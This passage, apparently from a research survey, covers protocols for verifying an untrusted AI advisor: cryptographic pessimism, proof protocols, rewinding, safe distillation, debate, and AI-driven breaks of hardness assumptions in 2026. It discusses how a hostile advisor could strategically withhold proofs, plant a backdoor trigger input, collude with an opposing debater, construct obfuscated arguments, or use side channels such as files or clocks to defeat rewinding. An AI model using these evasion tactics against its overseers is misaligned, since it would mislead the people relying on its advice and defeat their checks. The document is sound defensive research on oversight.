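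Most importantly, the principal has to know roughly what the advisor can compute. Wyeth's later doubts about the plan concern this requirement. A language model can do a huge amount of computation during training and store the results along with its other knowledge, so a principal who limits its computing time when it answers still knows little about what it can work out.

The principal needs a hardness assumption because the facts that determine the last five payoffs are already fixed, and the advisor might know them. She wouldn't need one if those payoffs depended on coins tossed after the advisor answered.

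### Pessimism and averaging

Wyeth and Demski call their rule cryptographic pessimism. The principal assumes the worst about facts that the advisor could have computed but chose not to reveal. She uses ordinary probabilities for facts that the advisor could not have computed.

A Bayesian would give every possibility a probability, including that the advisor is hostile, and average over them. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, give an example where averaging helps. A prize is behind one of N doors. An advisor knows where it is and recommends a door, but the player can't check the recommendation. A friendly advisor names the right door and a hostile one names a wrong door, so following the advice is better than guessing whenever the probability that the advisor is friendly is greater than 1/N. With ten doors and a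 20% chance that the advisor is friendly, following the advice doubles the player's chance of winning, from 10% to 20%. A player who assumed the worst would ignore the advice and miss that gain.

The doors are a special case because the player has so little to lose. Miller and colleagues are more interested in chess, where a player who ignores the advice may well win anyway. They propose training friendly and hostile chess advisors, both much stronger than the player they advise, and measuring how likely a friendly advisor must be before listening is worthwhile. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for dealing with powerful AI than a threshold of 20%.

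They also point out that a hostile advisor can say anything a friendly one can, so a friendly advisor may struggle to show that it is friendly. The proof channel reduces this problem because a hostile advisor can't get a false statement through it, so the principal has to think about motives only when the advisor is silent.

A careful Bayesian would also avoid the trap in the dollar game. She would reason that a friendly advisor able to reverse all ten numbers would have revealed all ten, including the failures. She would therefore take five silences as evidence of a hostile advisor and refuse the gamble, as the pessimist does. But in general, this reasoning requires probabilities for the advisor's goals, abilities and tactics, and it is hard to predict the tactics of something smarter than oneself. The pessimist needs to know only what the advisor can compute.

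Wyeth and Demski want a Bayesian theory that becomes pessimistic exactly when it should, but they have not found one. Wyeth is not convinced that consistency, the main Bayesian virtue, is the right goal when the uncertainty is about unfinished calculations.

In practice the principal can't be certain what the advisor can compute, so she still has to do some averaging. Suppose that, after seeing the five passes, she assigns probability q to the advisor being able to reverse the harder function, and assumes the worst in that case. The gamble is then worth 7.5 − 2.5q dollars, which is more than 6 as long as q is below 60%. She can accept that much doubt because she can lose so little. If the worst case were a stolen data centre, even a small q might make the gamble too risky.

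### What AI did to hardness assumptions in 2026

Nobody has proved that any function is hard to reverse. As complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), researchers lack the tools to prove strong lower bounds on how long problems take to solve, so they rely on assumptions. The best known is P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved quickly.

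If P equalled NP, every function that is easy to compute would also be easy to reverse, and the 7.5 dollar argument would fail. P ≠ NP would not be enough to make the argument work, because a problem can have some very hard cases and still be easy in typical ones. Whether P equals NP remains open, and in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Several narrower assumptions did badly in 2026.

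HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message comes from its supposed sender. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview had developed in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The attack exploits a previously unused symmetry in the lattice, a regular grid of points, on which HAWK is based. For the smallest version of the scheme, it cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

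Hard functions may still exist despite the attack. The computation it requires still grows exponentially with key size, so doubling the key size would restore the original security, and the attack does not work against other schemes. But the principal in the dollar game has to distinguish moderately hard functions from those that are out of reach, and in this case an AI took less than three days to show that a function thought to be out of reach was well within the moderately hard range.

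A full attack like this one is easy to confirm because, as Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. Subtler improvements take much longer to check, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result. The principal could therefore ask her advisor to look for weaknesses in the function she plans to use, and she could easily verify any practical attack it produced. If it reports nothing, she again has to decide what its silence means, since an advisor that has found a weakness it can exploit has every reason not to report it.

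The **Exponential Time Hypothesis** is a 1999 conjecture about 3-SAT, a puzzle that lists conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition offers three alternatives, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies them all. The hypothesis was that any method needs time of at least 2^(cn) for n variables, where c is a fixed positive number. In October OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent is proportional to n × log log n / √log n.

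The improvement is tiny in practice. Ignoring the constant, the factor that multiplies n is about 0.7 for a million variables and still about 0.36 for 10^100 variables, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT solvers already use.

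The refutation also gives nothing new for some hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, and the many results derived from the hypothesis may still be true. It does not directly break any one-way function. The hypothesis was about the worst cases of 3-SAT, so even if it had been true, it would not have given the principal a function that is hard to reverse for typical numbers.

Even so, the refutation should make her less confident in expert opinion about what is hard. In 2016 Fortnow listed the strong form of the hypothesis among the assumptions that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove soon, though he warned that nobody could be completely sure. The strong form has now been refuted too. The refutation may also affect cryptography. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites a further result that uses it to obtain a subexponential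 algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which underlies much of today's public-key cryptography.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some of the codes securing internet traffic are weaker than people thought. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were always there. The companies did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They said that the public faces no immediate threat, and that the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers use different mathematics that does not have these weaknesses.

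The statement does not suggest that hardness assumptions are failing in general. But a principal choosing a function today can't tell from it whether her choice is affected, unless she uses one of the standards it clears. The companies have good reasons for keeping the details secret, but from her point of view, somebody has computed a fact that matters to her decision and chosen not to reveal it. Cryptographic pessimism applies in this situation. An advisor as strong as those unreleased models might know the same fact.

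Some cryptographers see the year's results as good news. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in a cryptographic system should depend on whether it survives serious attempts to break it, and that AI makes those attempts more rigorous. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in this view, but there is evidence for it.

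In November, Anthropic released results about lattices, including a quantum attack on the structured lattices used in some of the new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that this attack would need vastly more computation than older attacks against the current standards. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and its work strengthened the theory behind them.

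A principal could reasonably prefer a function built on unstructured lattices for this reason. But surviving an attack is reassuring only if the attacker was about as capable as the advisor she is worried about. Human reviewers spent two years on HAWK without finding what Mythos Preview found. In ARAD, each new advisor is more capable than everything that came before it, so the evidence is always weakest for the advisor she is about to consult.

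She can reduce the risk by not relying on a single assumption. CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. The same idea works in the dollar game. Each test could use two hidden digits from unrelated functions, with a pass only if the digits differ. The advisor would have to break both functions to know the result. Guan and colleagues prefer proof protocols that need no hardness assumption.

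### Making silence costly

The principal can depend less on these assumptions if the advisor gains little by withholding. ARAD's training rewards only usable advice, and Wyeth and Demski would count only the value the advice is certain to have. In the first version of the dollar game, an advisor that revealed three passes and hid the rest would earn nothing, because a cautious principal would take the 6 dollars anyway.

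Developers could also include statements they have already proved, so that they know some silences are failures. Another precaution, suggested by Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth design, is to make the reward for each answer depend only on that answer. An advisor that pursues only the current reward has no reason to forgo it to influence later requests.

None of this stops an advisor that works hard in training and starts withholding proofs afterwards, so the protocol also has to limit what withholding can achieve. Wyeth and Demski suggest asking for proofs of a carefully chosen sequence of statements. One way to do this is to fix the order in advance and stop the first time the advisor gives no proof. The advisor can then choose only where the sequence ends. Ten requests have 11 possible outcomes instead of 1,024, and forty have 41 instead of about a trillion.

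Suppose the advisor in the dollar game has to reveal the ten numbers in order, failures included, until it chooses to stop. The principal who gives unrevealed numbers even odds then loses about 7 cents a game on average, down from about a dollar, even though she is no more suspicious than before. The advisor can now mislead her only if passes get three ahead of failures at some point and the later numbers then cancel the lead, which doesn't happen often.

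The drawback is that one difficult statement blocks everything after it. If the third of the engineer's forty statements is beyond her advisor, she gets two proofs instead of thirty. She can put the easiest statements first, but she would have to guess which ones a smarter mind will find easy.

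## Proof protocols with a single untrusted AI

A proof checker is little help with a claim that rests partly on human judgment. Suppose a company has 10,000 old contracts, and its AI advisor reports that a competent lawyer would find more than half of them enforceable. A lawyer could check this by reading all 10,000, but then the company wouldn't need the advisor. Interactive proofs let a weak verifier check an enormous computation while doing very little of it, but they need extra assumptions when the computation includes human judgments. Research on which assumptions are enough for a single untrusted AI began only in 2026.

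### Why the classical protocols need the whole computation

Shamir's 1990 theorem applies to computations that someone has specified step by step. Roughly, the verifier uses that specification to turn the computation into polynomials, then asks the prover for their values at random points. Most of these points don't correspond to anything that happens when the computation runs. A prover that substitutes a false polynomial will be wrong at almost every point, so checking a few random points exposes the substitution.

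Nobody can write down a lawyer's judgment in this way. The company can ask the lawyer whether contract 4,312 is enforceable, but it can't meaningfully ask for a judgment at a point partway between two contracts. Computer scientists call a black box like this an oracle, whether it is a person, a database or the web, and they call a question put to it an oracle query. (Armstrong and O'Rourke used "oracle" differently, to mean an AI.) A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold for every oracle.

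Shamir's theorem does not relativize. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute thinks an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Earlier researchers avoided this problem by adding a second AI to argue the opposite case, but their method assumes that one of the two AIs is truthful.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient protocol with a single prover can cover every computation that uses an oracle. Suppose the advisor claims that the number of enforceable contracts is even. One wrong answer among the 10,000 reverses the result. If the lawyer checks 100 contracts at random, she will miss a lie about a single contract 99% of the time. When the true answers follow no pattern, the verifier has no other way to detect the lie, so she has to check nearly all of them. Guan and colleagues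 add that efficient verification remains impossible even if the protocol only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

### Computations that tolerate some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues therefore look at robust computations, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the company knows that its review tolerates up to 5% wrong answers. If the advisor's conclusion is false, any list of answers that supports it must get more than 5% of them wrong. Each random check then misses the false answers with probability below 0.95, and the chance that 60 checks all miss is below

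0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

So asking the lawyer 60 questions keeps the risk under 5%, whether the company has 10,000 contracts or ten million. Asking about 270 lowers the risk to one in a million. If the company tolerates only 1% wrong answers, keeping the risk under 5% takes about 300 questions.

The spot checks work only if the advisor fixes its answers before it learns which ones the lawyer will check. Somebody also has to confirm that the answers, taken together, lead to the claimed conclusion. This requires no further questions to the lawyer, so classical methods can handle it. Chen and colleagues use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list. The verifier will probably reject the list unless changing a small fraction of the entries would make it support the claim.

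However, the verifier doesn't hold the list, so it has to ask the advisor for each entry it wants to read, and the advisor could make something up. This is easy to prevent if all the review's questions are fixed in advance. Each entry has a question and an answer. The verifier confirms the answer by putting the question to the lawyer, and uses a classical interactive proof to confirm that the question was the right one. Only one reply is then acceptable for each entry.

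### When later questions depend on earlier answers

In real reviews, later questions usually depend on earlier answers. The lawyer might first judge every contract. A program would then pick out the doubtful ones and generate a second set of questions about how they interact. To confirm that a second-stage question was the right one, the verifier needs the first-stage answers, including thousands that nobody has checked.

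The verifier could run another proof of proximity to show that the second-stage questions follow from the first-stage answers. But this establishes only that the questions follow from some list of answers close to the true one. Many such lists exist, and they may lead to different second-stage questions. The advisor could pick whichever list suits it after seeing what the verifier asks. Robustness doesn't prevent this, because it protects the final conclusion and not the intermediate questions.

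Chen and colleagues close the gap with checksums. At the start, the advisor sends a summary of its answers at every stage, computed so that any two different lists close to the true one have different summaries. For example, suppose each list is a row of numbers with at most one wrong entry, and the summary gives the sum of the entries and the sum of each entry multiplied by its position. Two different lists then differ in one or two places. If they differ in one place, their plain sums differ. If they differ in two, the plain sums match only if one entry is higher by exactly as much as the other is lower, and in that case the weighted sums differ because the two entries are in different positions. The advisor can still use a list with an error, but it has to commit to that list at the start.

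The verifier then works backwards from the last stage of questions. At each stage, a proof of proximity shows that the questions follow from earlier answers that match the checksums. The first-stage questions depend only on the contracts, so the verifier can check them with a classical proof.

The number of questions the lawyer must answer depends on the number of stages and the tolerated error rate, and hardly at all on the number of contracts. The verifier's computer does more work, because the checksums must be long enough to identify every tolerated error. With a million answers and a 5% tolerance, its work is proportional to the 50,000 tolerated errors. The verifier can reduce this work by assuming a lower tolerance than the review allows. At 0.1%, this number falls to 1,000, but the lawyer has to answer thousands of questions instead of dozens.

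A faster version uses cryptography and needs only a fixed number of messages, however long the computation. The advisor commits to its whole list with a hash tree, which lets it reveal single entries later but not alter them. The protocol is secure only if the advisor can't break the hash function, and after the events of 2026 a principal may not want to rely on that.

If the oracle is itself a polynomial of modest degree, one query is enough and the computation need not be robust. The advisor commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. A single false answer makes the second polynomial wrong at almost every point, so checking one random point will almost certainly expose it. A human oracle such as a lawyer does not meet this condition, but a database can be extended into a polynomial. However, the extension's value at a random point generally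 depends on every entry in the database, so the verifier needs a trustworthy source for that value.

### How much the robustness assumption leaves out

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the judges are human, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse is not very meaningful. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and going with the majority. They list how to make this precise among their open questions.

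Simple repetition does not seem to be enough. Suppose three lawyers judge every contract, and the company still wants to know whether the number of enforceable ones is even. The majority vote protects against most honest mistakes because they are scattered. But an advisor can choose where to lie, so it can still reverse the result by lying about two of the 30,000 answers, both on the same contract. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's theorem implies that asking everything three times does not make every computation robust.

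Robustness can also depend on facts that the company doesn't yet know. If 8,000 of the contracts are enforceable, up to 2,999 wrong answers would not change the conclusion that most are enforceable. If only 5,100 are, the limit is 99 wrong answers. If the true number is 4,950, the advisor needs only 51 lies to claim a majority, and a verifier that assumed a 5% tolerance and made 60 checks would miss all of them about 74% of the time. The protocol is therefore most reliable when the true number is far from half, and the company needs an independent reason to think that it is.

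Chen and colleagues also assume that the verifier has a complete description of the procedure but lacks the resources to carry it out. The company can describe its contract review as asking a lawyer about each contract and counting the answers. Nobody has a similar procedure for deciding whether to enter a new market, and how to verify that kind of work is another of their open questions. Even in the contract review, the lawyer's answers define what is correct, so if the lawyer consistently misses something, the protocol will confirm a conclusion that misses it too.

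### Rewinding the prover

Checksums and hash trees are needed because a prover that remembers the conversation can adapt its answers to it. Guan and colleagues instead remove the prover's memory by restoring the AI to a previously saved state, which whoever controls its computer can do. They call the resulting protocols rewindable interactive proofs.

The prover first works out a long record of the computation, including the lawyer's supposed answers, but does not send it. The verifier then saves the prover's state. It asks for one entry, restores the saved state, asks for another, and so on, so the prover answers every question as if it were the first.

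To see why rewinding helps, suppose the record includes a running count of enforceable contracts, and the prover claims a total of 6,000 when the true total is 4,000. The verifier asks for the count after contract 700, the count after contract 701, and the judgment on contract 701. A prover that remembers the first question can choose the second count to fit. A rewound prover has to give the second count without knowing about the first question. Each of its answers depends only on which entry the verifier requests, so the verifier is in effect checking a record that the prover wrote beforehand.

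A fixed record of a false conclusion must contain either an internal contradiction or many false judgments. The lawyer's spot checks catch false judgments. The prover has to encode the record with an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records differ in many places, so that the verifier can also find a contradiction by reading only a few entries.

The guarantee fails if the prover can store anything outside the state that the verifier restores. It could write "asked about 700" to a file, then read the file after the rewind and adapt as before. A log on another server or a second copy of the model would serve the same purpose. Even a clock might help, since the prover could use the time to estimate how many questions it had already been asked. All of these are side channels. The verifier therefore needs control over the machine, which a customer using another company's model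 over the internet does not have.

If the verifier has that control, the protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power and uses no cryptography. The verifier has to read the description of the computation once. After that, its work depends on the length of the input and output and the tolerated error rate, and only slightly on the size of the computation.

### Testing the protocol on handwritten digits

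Guan and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small neural network that predicts the digit from six pixels of an image and is right about 59% of the time. Each computation queried the oracle on many random six-pixel views of one image and checked whether the oracle predicted a given digit for most of them. The number of views ranged from 256 to 2^26 (about 67 million). The soundness error was 2^-40, or roughly one in a trillion.

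The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, and this barely changed with size. The arithmetic is the same as for the contracts. These computations typically tolerated about 31% wrong answers, and 0.69^76 is less than one in a trillion. As size grew, the verifier's running time rose from 0.45 to 1.9 milliseconds, while the time for the direct computation rose to about 16 milliseconds. Checking became faster than recomputing at around seven million queries. The prover's work took about 60 times as long as the direct computation.

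The timings make the protocol look worse than it would in real use, because the program had computed the network's answers in advance and only had to look them up. If a lawyer were answering the questions, the difference between 76 and 10,000 would matter immediately. The choice of images favored the protocol, though, because Guan and colleagues picked ones that gave robust computations. They also note that for a simple majority, the verifier could estimate the result without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The same is true of the contracts in their simplest form. The protocol is needed when later questions depend on earlier answers or when a program processes the answers in a complicated way, and the experiment tested neither case. It also used only honest provers, so the claim that cheating would fail rests on the mathematics.

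Guan and colleagues also compared rewinding with a leading cryptographic proof system on a computation without an oracle, and the rewinding prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. One reason is that a cheating prover in the cryptographic system can retry in private until it succeeds, so that system needs a much wider security margin. A rewound prover gets only one attempt per run, and the verifier sees any failure. But the comparison leaves out the work of saving and restoring the prover. With a large model, each restore means copying the model's state, and the verifier does this before every question.

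### Accepting a model that an untrusted AI built

A principal who does not want to consult the advisor for every answer could ask it to build a smaller model that she can run herself. The danger is that this model might behave well on almost every input but disastrously on one hidden input. Westover's theorem, from the post *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI*, gives conditions under which she could use the model despite this danger.

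The theorem concerns a game. The person wants a copy of some function g, which might be a careful human reviewer or a trusted team of people and AIs. An AI with unlimited computing power supplies a program f that supposedly does the same thing. On one particular input, selected at random and unknown to the person, a wrong output would be catastrophic. The person gets a testing period in which to query g, inspect f and question the AI. After that g is no longer available. For each new input, the person can exchange a few messages with the AI and must decide whether to flag the input, which means not relying on f there. To win, the person must do two things:

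- flag the dangerous input if f gets it wrong;
- flag only a small fraction of inputs if f is a correct copy and the AI has been honest throughout.

The second condition rules out flagging everything. The theorem also assumes that g belongs to a known class of functions with fairly short descriptions.

In the testing period, the person queries g on a large random sample of inputs and records the results. Any function in the class that disagrees with even one result drops out. The sample has to be large enough that the surviving functions all closely resemble g. Suppose the class contains 2^1000 functions, which is enough for every program that fits in 1,000 bits. A function that disagrees with g on more than 1% of inputs survives m random samples with probability at most 0.99^m. The chance that any such function survives is therefore at most 0.1% if

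2^1000 × 0.99^m ≤ 0.001

About 70,000 samples are enough to eliminate nearly all of this enormous class, because each extra bit of description adds only about 69 samples. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters would need about 1.1 trillion samples if nothing simpler described its behaviour. The hope expressed in the post is that acting acceptably has a much simpler description than human values as a whole.

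The person can't list the survivors, so the AI states how many there are and proves that number. A classical interactive proof works because g's answers are now a written table and counting requires no further oracle queries.

When a new input arrives, the AI has to show that many survivors give the same output as f. It uses a set-size protocol that Goldwasser and Michael Sipser devised in the 1980s. Suppose there are 10,000 survivors. The person picks a random rule that sorts them into 10,000 boxes, then picks a box at random. The AI must produce a survivor from that box that agrees with f on the new input. The person can run it against the table to confirm that it is a survivor, so the AI can't fake one. If 9,000 survivors agree with f, the box contains one of them about 59% of the time. If at most 1,000 agree, the box contains one at most 10% of the time. Repeating the exchange shows which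 case applies. If the AI can't show that most survivors agree, the person flags the input.

Every survivor disagrees with g on at most 1% of inputs. So on at least 90% of inputs, at least 90% of the survivors must agree with g, since otherwise the average disagreement would be above 1%. If f is a correct copy, an honest AI can pass the test on all of these inputs. The dangerous input is random, so it has at least a 90% chance of being one of them. If it is and f gets it wrong, at most 10% of the survivors make the same mistake, and the AI will almost certainly fail the test. An honest AI might still fail on up to 10% of inputs, and the dangerous input has up to a 10% chance of being among those. Ten times as many samples would cut both figures to 1%.

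If the AI refuses to take part, the input is flagged, so refusing makes the AI less useful but not more dangerous. This is an advantage over the proof channel, where the engineer couldn't tell what her advisor's silence meant.

The post lists several weaknesses of the theorem. The most serious is that the theorem assumes a random dangerous input, whereas a hostile designer would choose one from the few inputs where the survivors disagree. A rare phrase that triggers bad behaviour might never appear in 70,000 random samples, and many survivors could then share f's output on it. The AI also has to count functions in a set of up to 2^1000, which no physical computer could do by trying them one by one. It has to supply a proof for every input even after the principal has her own model, so she still depends on the AI. Finally, the theorem covers only one dangerous input, though the post suggests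 extending it to several may be easy.

### Verifiers who make mistakes

All of these guarantees assume that the verifier follows its instructions perfectly, which people do not. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies what guarantees remain when the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

In the main example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. She then picks requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The review ends if any check fails. Otherwise, she accepts the claim once the evidence from passed checks reaches a threshold fixed in advance.

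If a correctly executed check exposes a false claim with probability at least p, and the organizer executes it correctly with probability at least c, then a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − cp. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below δ, she needs k passes in a row, where

(1 − cp)^k ≤ δ

Zhang and colleagues prove that this works however the model adapts its answers, even if her mistakes in different rounds are related. But each extra check also gives her another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the model is honest and always cites the right entries, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is only c^k.

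With 20 requirements and one conflict, p is 1/20. If c is 95% and δ is 5%, the organizer needs 62 random checks to all pass, and a true claim is guaranteed only a 4% chance of being accepted. Checking each of the 20 requirements once would be better, because it takes about a third as many checks and a single conflict would escape at most 5% of the time. Random checks are inefficient here because the claim isn't robust, since a single conflict makes it false.

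Proof protocols work much better when each check is likely to catch an error. For example, to test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, a person can multiply both sides by a random vector of zeros and ones and compare the results. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices, and it exposes a wrong product at least half the time. If the person does each check correctly 95% of the time, five checks are enough to catch most wrong products, and a correct product has at least a 77% chance of passing all five. Zhang and colleagues analyse a similar case with assumed figures for mental effort. Five random checks meet their targets for both false acceptances and false rejections, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not.

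The organizer can also follow up on something suspicious, provided that each round still has a fixed chance of using a random check. If that chance is one half, p is halved and she needs about twice as many passes.

Justifying c is the hard part, because it has to hold after every possible conversation, including one with an advisor that is very good at finding answers people misread. A 95% success rate with ordinary answers is weak evidence of the rate with answers designed to mislead. Zhang and colleagues leave c to be estimated for each application. Their simulations used only language models, so they provide no estimate for people.

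### Language models as verifiers

A language model could do the checking instead. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model answer a multiple-choice question and support its answer with three to five specific claims. A second model could accept the argument, reject it or challenge the weakest claim. They counted an answer as reliable if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it. They measured whether accepted answers were right more often than the others. They do not claim soundness, because the verifier may miss flaws or reject good arguments at an unknown rate.

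On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, answers that counted as reliable were usually correct. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 77% of answers counted as reliable, and 84% of those were correct, compared with 52% of the rest. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini in the same roles, only 43% counted as reliable, but nearly 98% of those were correct.

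Asking the same model repeatedly can also provide such a signal. When Sonnet answered each question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those unanimous answers were correct. This is more accurate than checking with Haiku at similar coverage, but it took eight calls per question instead of about three. The two methods catch different errors. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 12 questions, and Haiku's checking did not clear 8 of those answers.

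On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, the signal from the same pair reversed. Only 15% of the answers that counted as reliable were correct, compared with about 22% of the rest. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, restored the signal, with 59% of the reliable answers correct against 31% of the rest. A principal who consults an advisor because its work is beyond her most needs the check on the hardest questions, but there she can trust a weak verifier's approval least, and it could even count against the answer.

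These experiments also assumed that the prover defends the answer it judges best. Zhang and colleagues later ran two stress tests in which they told the prover to defend a wrong answer. The verifier rejected most of these defences, but a sound protocol would have to reject nearly all such defences, even from a prover much better at arguing than the models tested.

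## Debate between two strong AIs before a weaker judge

In debate, two strong AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which wins. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. A single advisor can hide one lie among 10,000 contracts, because a lawyer who makes a few spot checks will probably miss it. A second advisor trying to expose the lie can lead her to it.

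### Following one disagreement to the end

Two debaters can quickly settle whether the number of enforceable contracts is even, which efficient single-prover protocols cannot do. Alice says the number is even and Bob says it is odd. Alice must then say whether the number is odd or even in the first 5,000 contracts and in the last 5,000. If her overall answer is wrong, either at least one of these answers is also wrong or the two visibly don't add up to it. Bob picks the half he disputes, and they keep halving as in Christiano's advisor game. After at most 14 splits they disagree about a single contract, which the lawyer reads.

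The lawyer can ignore every other branch because a false claim has a false part however Alice divides it. If Alice is honest, she can give a true answer at every step, but if she is lying, she eventually has to defend a falsehood small enough for the lawyer to recognise.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can decide any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory. Chen and colleagues explain that this result, unlike Shamir's theorem for a single prover, relativizes, meaning that it still holds when all parties can query the same black box. It therefore also covers computations that include human judgments.

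Perfect play is a demanding condition, and Chen and colleagues identify three assumptions that debate needs in practice:

- The debaters have equal ability. A weaker Bob might not know which half of the contracts contains the error.
- They really are opponents. If Bob gains nothing by winning, or has agreed to share the reward with Alice, he can dispute a half that is correct and let the lie through.
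- One of them argues for the truth. If Alice says that 6,000 contracts are enforceable, Bob says 5,000 and the true number is 4,000, Bob can win without being right.

The third assumption holds only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true of every subject. On the first assumption, Irving has said that the debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the material she is using. He expects a much stronger Alice to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

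### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters do not, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could exploit this limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises the problem, which is known as obfuscated arguments. A debater splits a false claim into parts, only one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one.

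For example, suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 89, so she splits the possible factors into nine ranges (2 to 9, 10 to 19, and so on up to 80 to 89) and claims that each contains no factor. The first eight claims are true, but the last is false because 83 divides 8,051, which Bob can find out with a little arithmetic.

If the number is 600 digits long, Bob may have no way to find a factor. Both debaters can still use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't find a factor. They know that one of Alice's ranges must contain one, but not which range. If Bob guesses, he will probably choose a range with no factor in it, and Alice will win with a claim that both know is false.

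The same thing could happen with less tidy material. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare it to reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where they are, and the author may not know either.

Bob could claim that any long argument, including a correct one, contains a flaw he can't locate. If the judge sided with him whenever he made this claim, Bob could defeat correct arguments.

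### Betting on probabilities

Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol, which they developed with Georgios Piliouras, doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits up the claim and chooses which part to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. Each round has four steps:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into parts.
2. Bob gives a probability for each part, taking into account how the earlier parts turned out.
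3. A computer draws a verdict for each part at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the current claim would then be true.
4. Alice picks one part, which becomes the claim for the next round.

Alice also bets on whether the probability that Bob gave the current claim in the previous round was too low or too high. Her reward is

w × a × (M − p)

where p is Bob's earlier probability and M is 1 if the claim came out true in the draw and 0 otherwise. The direction of her bet, a, is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 if she thinks he was about right. The weight w grows from round to round. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. In the last round a human judges the claim directly, and that verdict replaces the random draw. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer to the original question matches a draw from Bob's probability for it.

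Suppose Alice is honest and Bob gives her true claim a probability of only 20%. If his probabilities for the parts imply 90%, Alice bets "too low" and gains an average of 0.7 times the weight. To avoid this, Bob has to underrate at least one of the parts as well, and Alice pursues that part. Eventually, either Bob starts telling the truth or the human gives a verdict. Because the weights grow, Alice then wins more than she lost earlier.

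Now suppose Alice is lying about the 600-digit number. Bob can say that it isn't prime and that exactly one of the nine ranges contains a factor, but that he doesn't know which. He gives each range an 8/9 chance of containing no factor. If Alice knows no more than he does about which range it is, she can't expect to make money by betting against these odds. Betting "too low" on a range wins her 1/9 eight times out of nine and loses her 8/9 the other time, for an average of zero.

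The main theorem has two halves:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every part correctly and her argument is stable (a condition explained below), honesty guarantees her a minimum average reward, however powerful Bob is.
- Soundness: whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power who can hold her average reward to about that minimum multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly.

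An Alice who is right 80% of the time therefore earns at most about 80% of what an honest Alice is guaranteed. If Bob always responds as well as he can, Alice does best by answering correctly almost every time.

This result is about incentives over many debates, so the judge can't use it to decide who is right in any particular one. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that needs the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice, so developers would have to hope that training finds something similar.

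### The stability condition and its correction

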